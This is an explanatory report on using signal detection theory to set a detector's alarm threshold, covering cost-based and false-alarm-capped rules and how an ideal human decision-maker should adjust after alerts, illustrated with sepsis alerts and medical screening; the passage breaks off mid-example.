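# Setting a Detector's Threshold with Signal Detection Theory When a Person Makes the Final Decision

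## Detectors, errors and thresholds: the ideas needed

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to tell two states of the world apart when the evidence is noisy. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s for receivers that had to pick faint signals out of electrical noise, and psychologists and radiologists later adopted it. The thing being looked for is called the signal, and its absence is called noise. A detector is any device, test or program that turns the evidence about a case into a score or an alarm. Most detectors have a threshold, the level of evidence above which they raise an alarm. Somebody has to choose that level, and the choice is harder when the alarm goes to a person who makes the final decision.

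US hospitals face this choice with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors try to treat early. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program inside the electronic patient record, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold set by the health system, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, checked the program's second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, during a period when staff did not see its scores. They used a threshold of 25, the developer's recommended starting point. The program flagged 62.0% of the 1,049 stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the stays without it. Because far more stays were without sepsis, about six of every seven alerts were false. A higher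 threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more patients with sepsis. Where should the threshold be if a clinician will look at the patient before anything is done?

### Four outcomes and two rates

A case is either signal or noise, and the detector either alarms or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below follow from the rates that Tuttle and colleagues report.

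| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (1,049 stays) | Hit: 650 | Miss: 399 |
| No sepsis (30,902 stays) | False alarm: about 3,830 | Correct rejection: about 27,070 |

The hit rate is the share of signal cases that the detector flags (650 of 1,049), and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise cases that it flags (3,830 of 30,902). The remaining signal cases are misses and the remaining noise cases are correct rejections, so these two rates are enough to describe the table's rows. The base rate is the share of all cases that are signals, here 3.3%. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and the correct-rejection rate "specificity". From here on, this report uses "sensitivity" only in its different, signal detection theory sense, which is defined below.

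The share of correct decisions is a poor summary of the table. The sepsis program classified 87% of these stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have classified 97% of them correctly.

### The two bell curves

No threshold gets rid of both kinds of error, because the evidence from signal cases overlaps with the evidence from noise cases. In the standard model, the evidence about a case is a single number. This number follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution across noise cases, and another with the same width but a higher average across signal cases. The hit rate is the proportion of the signal distribution above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of the noise distribution above it.

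Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the noise curve has an average of 0, the signal curve has an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In the example it is 2. In practice nobody sees the curves, and d′ has to come from the two rates:

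d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula works because z(hit rate) is the distance from the threshold up to the signal average, and −z(false-alarm rate) is the distance from the noise average up to the threshold. Adding them gives the distance between the two averages, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

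The threshold needs a scale too. The usual zero is the midpoint between the two averages, where the curves cross, and the threshold's distance from that point carries the letter c:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In the example c = −0.5. A negative value marks a lenient threshold, with many alarms, and a positive value a strict one. (Some texts count from a different place. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures c from the noise average, so d′/2 has to come off those figures before they match the ones here.)

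Another way to describe a threshold is by how strong the evidence must be to trigger an alarm. The likelihood ratio at any point on the scale is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve. It is how many times as often that exact evidence occurs among signal cases as among noise cases. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is called β. In the example, the heights are 0.1295 and 0.3521, so β = 0.37. Because β is below 1, the detector alarms on some evidence that is more typical of noise than of signal.

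For curves of equal width there is a simple link between β and c. The height of a bell curve at a distance t from its average is proportional to exp(−t²/2). Measured from the midpoint, the signal average lies at +d′/2 and the noise average at −d′/2. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of heights at c gives

ln β = ½(c + d′/2)² − ½(c − d′/2)² = d′ × c

since everything cancels except the cross terms. The example agrees: 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and e⁻¹ = 0.37. The link matters because the rule for the cheapest threshold, which the next section derives from the base rate and the costs of errors, gives a value of β, and somebody then has to turn it into a place on the detector's scale. That place is c = ln β / d′. For the same β, a weak detector's threshold lies further from the midpoint than a strong detector's.

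### Moving the threshold

Keep the two curves of the example where they are and slide the threshold upwards:

| Threshold c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 | 2.72 |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2.0) = 2 | 7.39 |

From the top row to the bottom, false alarms fall from 309 to 23 per thousand noise cases, and misses rise from 67 to 500 per thousand signal cases. The detector's ability to tell signal from noise is the same in every row. Only a larger d′ can reduce both errors at once, and that requires better evidence or better use of it.

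Comparing detectors by a single accuracy figure hides this distinction. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first correctly judges 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones, while the second correctly judges 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, and the second person is just readier to call a face familiar. Their average accuracies, 84% and 74%, make this look like a difference in memory.

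All this assumes that both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain. They consider the assumption of equal standard deviations especially doubtful. If either assumption fails, the calculated d′ will change with the threshold even though the overlap of the curves has not changed, and a single pair of rates is not enough to detect the failure.

In small samples, the false-alarm rate can be exactly 0 or the hit rate exactly 1, and either gives an infinite z. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four counts. This changes d′ little when the correction isn't needed. With 47 hits in 60 signal cases and 21 false alarms in 60 noise cases, Landy gets a d′ of 1.17 without the correction and 1.15 with it.

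### How to read an ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left, where the detector hardly ever alarms, and the most lenient are at the top right, where it nearly always does. The four rows of the table above are four points on one curve.

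A detector with d′ = 0 has a straight diagonal ROC curve, on which every gain in hits comes with an equal gain in false alarms. As d′ grows, the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false alarm rate is 0. Changing the threshold therefore moves the detector along its curve, while changing its sensitivity moves it to a different curve. Lowering the threshold slightly adds hits in proportion to the height of the signal curve at the threshold and false alarms in proportion to the height of the noise curve there, so the slope of the ROC curve at any point is the ratio of these heights, β.

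An analyst can also use several points from one detector to check the assumption of equal widths. If the analyst plots z values instead of rates, the points should fall on a straight line whose slope equals the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation. A slope far from 1 means d′ is the wrong summary.

The area under the curve is then the usual substitute. It runs from 0.5 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal case scores higher than a randomly chosen noise case. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an area of 0.92. However, the area averages over all thresholds, including ones no hospital would use, and it does not account for how common the signal is.

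### What an alarm is worth

Hit and false-alarm rates start from the true state of the case. The clinician who receives an alert starts from the other end and wants to know how likely it is that this patient has sepsis. That probability is the predictive value of the alarm, and Bayes' rule supplies it. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then a share pH of all cases are hits and a share (1 − p)F are false alarms, so

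predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

A detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is very good, with a d′ of about 3.3. If one case in a thousand is a signal, then among 100,000 cases the detector catches 95 of the 100 signals and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 noise cases. Of its 5,090 alarms, 95 are true, which is a predictive value of 1.9%. The same detector's predictive value is 16% at a base rate of 1% and 68% at a base rate of 10%. It reaches 95% only when half of all cases are signals.

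A stricter threshold can still leave most alarms false, while the detector misses many more signals. If the owner of this detector cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the hit rate falls to 58%. There are now 58 true alarms and about 100 false ones, and the detector misses 42 signals instead of 5. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, likewise argued that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no crash is coming.

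Such alarms still carry information. In the first version of the example, an alarm raises the probability of a signal nineteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 19,000. For the sepsis program at a threshold of 25, an alert raises the probability from 3.3% to 14.5%, and silence lowers it to 1.5%. A probability of 14.5% is a good reason to examine the patient, but only a weak reason to start treatment without an examination. An ideal clinician would need less further evidence before treating after an alert than after silence, which a later section makes precise.

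The base rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the same program through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each health system, they chose the threshold that gave a 60% hit rate.

| Health system | Threshold score | Base rate | False-alarm rate | ROC area | Predictive value |
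|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 0.92 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best ROC area and the lowest false-alarm rate, yet its alerts were less often right than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. The threshold column holds a warning of its own. The score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's number may get a very different detector. (Each of the four had tuned the program to its own past patients, which is probably part of the reason.)

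All of these figures also depend on what counts as a case. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each hospital stay once. For patients with sepsis they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. They warn that rates based on such different stretches of time should not be paired, so calculating d′ from the 62.0% and the 12.4% would be a mistake. When they instead counted each hour separately and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the ROC area dropped from 0.86 to 0.62 and the predictive value from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly count is closer to what a ward nurse would experience.

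### Where the theory came from

Signal detection theory began with a problem in electronics. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) imagined an observer who receives a varying voltage and has to decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise, and they worked out the best receiver for several such cases. Radar was the pressing application. The mathematics came from statistical decision theory, and a false alarm is a "type I error" in hypothesis testing. In the same year, Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the idea to human vision, treating a person looking for a faint light as a receiver with internal noise. David Green and Swets brought the work together in a 1966 book, and it spread from there through psychology.

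Signal detection theory helped explain an existing problem in medicine. In 1949 L. H. Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was disturbing and mysterious until researchers found that the disagreement arose partly because some radiologists had lower thresholds, meaning they needed less evidence than others to call an X-ray abnormal.

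A person therefore has a d′ and a threshold just as a machine does. So does a person working with a machine, if we count the hits and false alarms in their final decisions. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, consider this common measure one of the theory's advantages. They also think the theory often separates signal from noise too sharply. US rules define a conflict between two aircraft as a separation of less than 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but a controller with many planes climbing and descending may reasonably treat 8 miles as urgent.

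d′ can be measured both for a detector alone and for a person using it, so the two can be compared. In a small baggage-screening experiment, Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search X-ray images with a simulated aid whose advice they could accept or reject. The most reliable version of the aid had a d′ of 2.56 by itself. When it gave graded warnings to the six students assigned to it, their final decisions had an average d′ of 1.87, which was worse than the aid alone.

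## Setting the threshold when the detector decides alone

In the simplest case, the detector acts without a person checking its decision. For example, a spam filter removes a message from the inbox, or a bank's program blocks a card payment. The best threshold is the one with the lowest average loss per case. It depends on the base rate and on the loss from each of the four outcomes.

### From costs to a threshold

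Let p be the base rate, and let C_H, C_M, C_FA and C_CR be the costs of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection, with benefits counted as negative costs. At a particular value of the evidence, x, the signal curve has height s(x) and the noise curve has height n(x). Among the cases that produce this value, signal cases occur in proportion to p·s(x) and noise cases in proportion to (1 − p)·n(x).

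The detector has to treat all these cases alike, because the evidence is the same in each. If it flags them, the cost is proportional to

p·s(x)·C_H + (1 − p)·n(x)·C_FA

and if it stays silent, the cost is proportional to

p·s(x)·C_M + (1 − p)·n(x)·C_CR

Flagging is cheaper when the first sum is smaller than the second, which happens when

p·s(x)·(C_M − C_H) > (1 − p)·n(x)·(C_FA − C_CR)

Dividing both sides by p·n(x)·(C_M − C_H) leaves the likelihood ratio on the left, so the detector should flag a case when s(x)/n(x) is above

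β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(C_FA − C_CR)/(C_M − C_H)]

The total cost is the sum of the costs at every value of x, and the choice at one value does not affect the cost at any other, so taking the lower-cost action at each value gives the lowest total. Nowak (2011) derives the rule this way in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, and Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to the 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The division is valid only if each error costs more than the correct decision it replaces. The derivation does not require normal curves, but if the curves are normal and equally wide, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the evidence, and the rule becomes a single cutoff at c = ln β*/d′ from the midpoint.

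The first factor in β* is the number of noise cases for each signal case. The second is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection, divided by how much worse a miss is than a hit. The threshold should therefore be stricter when signals are rarer and more lenient when misses are more harmful.

The formula uses differences between costs, so the costs of the two errors alone are not enough to set β*. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) applies the formula to lead poisoning, with costs from a 1991 medical analysis: $6,159 for a miss, $4,361 for a hit, $168 for a false alarm and $63 for a correct rejection. The base rate was 12%, so β* = (0.88/0.12) × (105/1,798) = 0.43. An analyst who compared only $168 with $6,159 would get 0.20, because that comparison ignores how much a correctly diagnosed patient still costs. If a disease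 has no effective treatment, a hit saves almost nothing compared with a miss, and β* becomes very large however severe the disease is.

### The same rule for probabilities and for ROC curves

Many detectors give a probability instead of a raw score. The probability is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the cases that receive a value of 20% really are signals. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing and a case has a calibrated probability q of being a signal. Flagging it costs (1 − q)·C_FA on average, and leaving it costs q·C_M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

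q > C_FA/(C_FA + C_M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag every case with more than a 10% chance of being positive. The common cutoff of 50% minimises the number of errors, but it minimises their total harm only when both kinds of error are equally bad.

This formula has no separate term for the base rate because q already includes it. That makes the rule convenient, but it can go wrong if the base rate changes between training and use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explicitly assumes no such change when it derives the probability threshold. If the base rate does change, somebody has to correct the probabilities before applying the threshold, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a formula for doing so. The correction divides the odds of the score by the old base-rate odds and multiplies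 by the new ones. For example, a score of 30% from a program calibrated where 10% of cases are signals corresponds to less than 4% where only 1% are. The correction works if the mix of cases has changed but the two evidence curves have not.

One can also find the best threshold on the ROC curve. The slope of the curve at any threshold is β, so expected loss is lowest where the slope is β*. To find that point on paper, one can lay a ruler at that slope and slide it towards the top left corner until it is about to leave the curve.

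We can also choose between two separate points by comparing the slope of the line between them with β*. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who could read mammograms strictly, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, or leniently, with rates of 95% and 50%. Going from strict to lenient raises the hit rate by 15 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 30, so the slope is 0.5, and the lenient reading is better if β* is below 0.5. If 5% of the women have cancer, β* is below 0.5 only when a missed cancer is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

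### A worked example

Suppose a detector has a d′ of 3, the base rate is 1%, a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, and correct decisions cost nothing. Then β* = 99 × (1/50) = 1.98. The threshold lies ln(1.98)/3 = 0.23 standard deviations above the midpoint, which gives a hit rate of about 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. The table compares this threshold with others for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are signals. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

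| Policy | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Fewest errors (β = 99, c = 1.53) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 12 | 2,575 |
| Lowest cost (β = 1.98, c = 0.23) | 89.8 | 10.2 | 416 | 924 |
| Midpoint (β = 1, c = 0) | 93.3 | 6.7 | 661 | 995 |
| Always alarm | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The second row has the highest accuracy, with 63 errors compared with 426 for the lowest-cost policy. But its cost is almost three times as high, because most of its errors are misses. Lynn and Barrett (2014) make the same point about people in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, showing that accuracy and benefit agree when only the base rate is unequal but diverge when the payoffs are unequal.

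A low share of true alarms does not by itself show that the threshold is too lenient. At the threshold that minimizes expected loss, only 18% of alarms are true, and that figure is an average over strong and weak alarms. A case exactly at the threshold has a 1 in 51 chance of being a signal, just under 2%, and flagging it carries the same expected loss as staying silent.

The midpoint does nearly as well here, but only because β* is close to 1. Analysts often choose the cutoff with the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which sets β* at 1 regardless of the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a report by Scurich, John and Burns for the US Department of Homeland Security, uses this shortcut in its introductory example and the full formula in its later analysis. At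 a base rate of 1%, the shortcut is correct only if a miss is exactly 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Finding the threshold from real data

In practice nobody knows the two curves exactly, but the rule needs only the detector's scores on a set of past cases.

1. Collect cases whose true state somebody has established without using the detector.
2. At each possible cutoff, work out the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. These points are the empirical ROC curve.
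3. Estimate the base rate in the place where the detector will work, and the costs of the four outcomes.
4. Calculate p·(1 − H)·(C_M − C_H) + (1 − p)·F·(C_FA − C_CR) at each cutoff, and take the cutoff with the lowest result.
5. Repeat the calculation with high and low guesses for the base rate and the costs.

The first step is difficult. Swets and colleagues warn that if the detector's own output is used to help determine the true state, its measured accuracy will be too high. If only surgery can reveal the true state, the sample will also consist mostly of patients ill enough to need it, who tend to be the easy cases. The sample can contain a larger share of signals than the real world does, because H and F do not depend on that share, but the base rate must then come from another source.

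Step 4 works for curves of any shape. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) instead fits skewed curves to the scores and minimises the same expected cost. If the signal curve is wider than the noise curve, extremely low scores are also more typical of signals than of noise, so the likelihood-ratio rule would flag both ends of the scale. The second cutoff this creates seldom matters much. If the signal curve in the worked example were 1.5 times as wide, the second cutoff would lie 6.5 standard deviations below the noise average, where there are practically no cases. The main cutoff would move only from 1.73 to 1.71 standard deviations above the noise average, but misses would nearly double, from 10 to 19 per hundred signals.

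With few signal cases, chance may partly determine which cutoff has the lowest cost in the sample. Repeating step 4 on random resamples of the cases shows how much the chosen cutoff varies, and testing the original cutoff on a new set of cases gives a fair estimate of its cost.

The base rate deserves at least as much care as the costs. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose makers chose thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, although wrongly telling someone they may have HIV is a very different mistake from wrongly discarding a pint of blood. They also stayed the same across groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With constant costs, β* should have ranged from about 3,000 for the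 donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

Kaivanto and Steel work through a similar case for tuberculosis. They use a 1971 estimate that a miss is 400 times as costly as a false alarm, and assume a weak test with a d′ of 1.

| Population | Base rate | β* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.0 | 14% | 2% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.1 | 40% | 10% |
| Lusaka, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 96% | 78% |

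Even at 400 to 1, the best American threshold misses six cases in seven, because there are 2,000 healthy people for each ill one. No one would want to use the test at either end of the table alone. The formula gives the lowest-cost threshold for a detector, but the detector may still not be good enough to use. In the worked example, lowering d′ from 3 to 2 would raise the lowest possible cost from 924 to about 2,165, a far larger increase than most mistakes in setting the threshold would cause.

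Kaivanto and Steel call the base rate a more powerful lever than the costs. This is true in practice because base rates differ between places by factors of hundreds or thousands, while estimates of costs usually differ by less. For rare signals, doubling the base rate moves the threshold only as much as doubling the cost of a miss does.

How much does a wrong input cost? In the worked example a miss really costs 50 false alarms. If the analyst sets the threshold with some other figure, the results are these:

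| Assumed cost of a miss | Actual total cost | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,597 | 73% |
| 25 | 993 | 7% |
| 50 | 924 | none |
| 100 | 998 | 8% |
| 500 | 1,771 | 92% |

An error by a factor of two hardly matters, but an error by a factor of ten raises the expected cost substantially. The same holds for the base rate. A team that tuned this detector on a test set with 10% signals and forgot to adjust for the real 1% would incur an expected cost of 1,844, twice the minimum. Estimates therefore only need to have the right order of magnitude. Scurich and colleagues add that a misplaced threshold does more harm with a strong detector than with a weak one. With equal base rates and equal costs, the best threshold lowers the expected cost per case from 0.50 to 0.07 at a d′ of 3, but only to 0.40 at a d′ of 0.5.

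The calculation also assumes that the signals don't change in response to the threshold, but attackers may adapt to it. Scurich and colleagues learned that the US Transportation Security Administration does not use a fixed cutoff when it picks low-risk passengers for faster screening. A better score only raises the chance of selection, so an attacker can never count on being selected. In their model, at a d′ of 2, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubled the expected loss from errors, from 0.16 to 0.30 per passenger. The model does not assess whether the deterrence justifies that increase.

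### Capping the false-alarm rate instead

Sometimes nobody is willing to say how bad a miss is, or a regulation or contract fixes the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The usual approach is then to cap the false-alarm rate and get as many hits as possible under the cap. This is called the Neyman-Pearson criterion, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) states their lemma, which says that a likelihood-ratio test has at least as high a hit rate as any other test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate. Flagging a given value of the evidence adds some hits and some false alarms, and the likelihood ratio is proportional to the number of hits per false alarm. A detector therefore gets the most hits by flagging the values with the highest ratios first and stopping when it reaches the cap.

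With normal curves, a 5% cap on false alarms puts the threshold 1.65 standard deviations above the noise average, whatever the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) contrasts this with the threshold that minimises the number of errors. When signals become twice as common as noise in its example, the error-minimising threshold drops to 0.65 and the false-alarm rate reaches 25.7%, while the capped threshold stays at 1.65. A fixed threshold is useful if the cap is a promise to people who might be falsely accused, but it is a drawback if signals have become more common and the detector ought to catch more of them.

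A cap on the false-alarm rate can also cause many misses. Scurich and colleagues calculate that a detector with a d′ of 1 misses about 60% of signals under a 10% cap and about 90% under a 1% cap. They note that a d′ of 3 or more is rare among the diagnostic tests in use.

Meeting a cap takes more care than it seems. The obvious method is to take a sample of noise cases and set the threshold so that exactly the permitted share lies above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show that this fails, because the true rate can easily be higher than the rate in the sample. With 100 noise cases and a cap of 10%, leaving ten cases above the threshold breaks the cap 58% of the time. Their remedy uses noise cases that played no part in training the detector. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson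 Classification*, write out the formula. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n noise scores and the cap is α, the probability of breaking the cap is at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) of [n!/(j!(n − j)!)] × (1 − α)^j × α^(n−j)

The user picks the smallest k for which v(k) is below a tolerated risk. If the tolerated risk is 10%, k is 95, so only five of the 100 noise cases may lie above the threshold. With fewer than 22 noise cases, no threshold can keep the risk below 10%.

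The cap seems to avoid the question of costs, but it answers it indirectly. Every point on the ROC curve has a slope, and a cost-minimiser would choose that point if β* equalled the slope. So a cap with slope β fits a miss that costs [(1 − p)/p]/β false alarms. For the detector in the worked example, the implied prices are:

| Cap on false alarms | Hit rate | β | Implied cost of a miss at 1% base rate | At 0.1% base rate |
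|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 1.5 | 64 false alarms | 647 false alarms |
| 1% | 75% | 11.9 | 8.3 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 118 | 0.84 | 8.5 |

At a base rate of 1%, a manager who picks a false-alarm rate of 0.1% because it sounds careful is treating a miss as less serious than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel do this calculation for the 5% significance level that many sciences use. At a d′ of 2, the slope of the ROC curve at that level is 3.63. If half of all tested hypotheses are true, the 5% level makes sense only if a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a false negative. If one in a hundred is true, it makes sense only if a false negative is 27 times as bad as a false positive.

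Someone who knows the costs but not the base rate can instead minimize the larger of two expected costs, one for signal cases and one for noise cases. The MIT notes also mention this option. In the worked example, it puts the threshold one standard deviation below the midpoint and flags 31% of noise cases. If the base rate is in fact 1%, the total cost is about 3,085, more than three times the minimum, and even a rough guess at the base rate would have led to a lower cost.

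### Who should set the costs?

A common objection is that analysts should not set these costs because they are value judgements. Scurich and colleagues agree that the acceptable trade-off is "an inherently subjective value judgment". A statistician has no special knowledge of how many healthy people should undergo needless tests so that one ill person gets treatment. Officials often avoid the question. Swets and colleagues ask how many safe people a hospital should detain as dangerous to prevent the release of one who will become violent, and note that no court has answered with a number.

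Philosophers of science have debated the same question. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be, so scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that they can, by reporting probabilities and leaving acceptance to others. Jeffrey's answer is attractive when a person will read the probability and decide, but it doesn't help with a detector that acts alone. Such a detector must either alarm or stay silent in every case, so somebody has to set the threshold.

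Swets and colleagues therefore answer that any threshold implies some weighing of costs and benefits, and that it may be better to state it. People can criticize and improve a stated ratio, but they can't argue with an appeal to intuition. In one of their examples, the US Federal Aviation Administration considered a detector for explosives in luggage with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. One estimate put the result at 5 million false alarms for every true one, which corresponds to about 95 million harmless bags for each bomb. With equal-width curves, the two rates put β at 1. Even with so many false alarms, the threshold is right if a missed bomb costs as much as 95 million needless searches. At a hypothetical $10 per search, that is $950 million, and people can debate whether a missed bomb costs that much.

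But Kaivanto and Steel stress that the implied ratio is a reconstruction, and that the people who chose the threshold may have acted from habit or convenience. The same threshold also fits many combinations of base rate and costs, so a critic must know the base rate before drawing any conclusion about values. In 2003, for example, tuberculosis was 15 times as common in the prisons of Rio de Janeiro state as in its general population. Using the general threshold in the prisons amounts to treating a missed case there as about one-fifteenth as serious as one in the general population. Kaivanto and Steel read such a policy as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives.

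The threshold also depends on who values the outcomes. The 400-to-1 ratio for tuberculosis came from asking physicians about the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient and to society, but also about their own self-esteem, reputation and fee. A patient or an insurer would probably have given a different ratio. The analyst can reasonably set out the hits, misses and false alarms at each threshold, and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for the consequences.

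The parties may not need to agree exactly on how many false alarms a miss is worth. Suppose that in the worked example one side says 25 and the other says 100. If they use the threshold for 50, each side's expected loss, by its own valuation, is only about 8% higher than at the threshold it prefers. If they start from 5 and 500, the same compromise roughly doubles the expected loss for both, and they will have to settle their disagreement over what a miss is worth.

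## The best threshold for a detector and an ideal decision-maker

A clinician who receives a sepsis alert examines the patient and decides whether to treat, so the consequences depend on the clinician's decision. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement with automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms in mind, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator, who can then check the data and confirm or reject the alarm. Sorkin and Woods showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the monitor the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own, is not the best one for the monitor and the operator together.

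How far off the threshold is depends on what the operator does with an alarm. An ideal operator knows the base rate, the costs and the detector's two error rates, and combines these with their own evidence without mistakes. Real operators fall short of this, but the ideal sets the upper limit on what an operator and detector can achieve together.

### The person's two thresholds

Robinson and Sorkin worked out the ideal response in the same year, in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*. The detector gives its output first, and the person then compares their own evidence with a threshold. This threshold is called a contingent criterion because it depends on the detector's output.

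An alarm raises the probability of a signal from the base rate to the alarm's predictive value, and silence lowers it below the base rate. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe the ideal person as replacing the base rate in β* with this new probability. The derivation otherwise uses the same rule as for a detector alone.

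Call the detector's hit rate H_A and its false-alarm rate F_A. The base rate enters β* through the factor (1 − p)/p, the number of noise cases for each signal case. Among cases with an alarm, that number is (1 − p)F_A/(pH_A). Among cases without one, it is (1 − p)(1 − F_A)/[p(1 − H_A)]. The person's two thresholds are therefore

β_alarm = β* × F_A/H_A

β_silence = β* × (1 − F_A)/(1 − H_A)

Any detector better than chance has a hit rate above its false-alarm rate, so the decision-maker's threshold falls after an alarm and rises when there is no alarm. The sepsis program has a hit rate of 62.0% and a false-alarm rate of 12.4%. After an alert, a clinician should therefore be willing to treat on evidence one-fifth as strong as they would need without the program, and when there is no alert they should want evidence 2.3 times as strong.

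The ratio between the two thresholds does not contain β* or anything about the person, so, as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) points out, the ideal shift depends only on the quality of the detector. Doctors using the same detector should all adjust their thresholds by the same factor, however cautious or skilled they are. But on the scale of the evidence, the threshold lies at c = (ln β)/d′_H, where d′_H is the person's sensitivity, so someone with lower sensitivity has to move their threshold further to apply the same factor.

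The pair's hit rate is then a mixture of two kinds of signal case, those that the detector flagged and those that it missed. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out the calculation. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. After an alarm the person says "signal" in a share H_alarm of signal cases and F_alarm of noise cases, where

H_alarm = Φ(d′_H/2 − c_alarm) and F_alarm = Φ(−d′_H/2 − c_alarm)

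H_silence and F_silence follow in the same way from c_silence. The combined rates are

H = H_A × H_alarm + (1 − H_A) × H_silence

F = F_A × F_alarm + (1 − F_A) × F_silence

These formulas depend heavily on the assumption that, once we know whether a case is signal or noise, the detector's error is unrelated to the person's.

### An example with equal partners

Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the detector and the person both have a d′ of 1, half of all cases are signals, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Then β* = 0.5, and either one working alone should use a threshold of ln 0.5 = −0.69. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 2 and correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost per case is 0.405.

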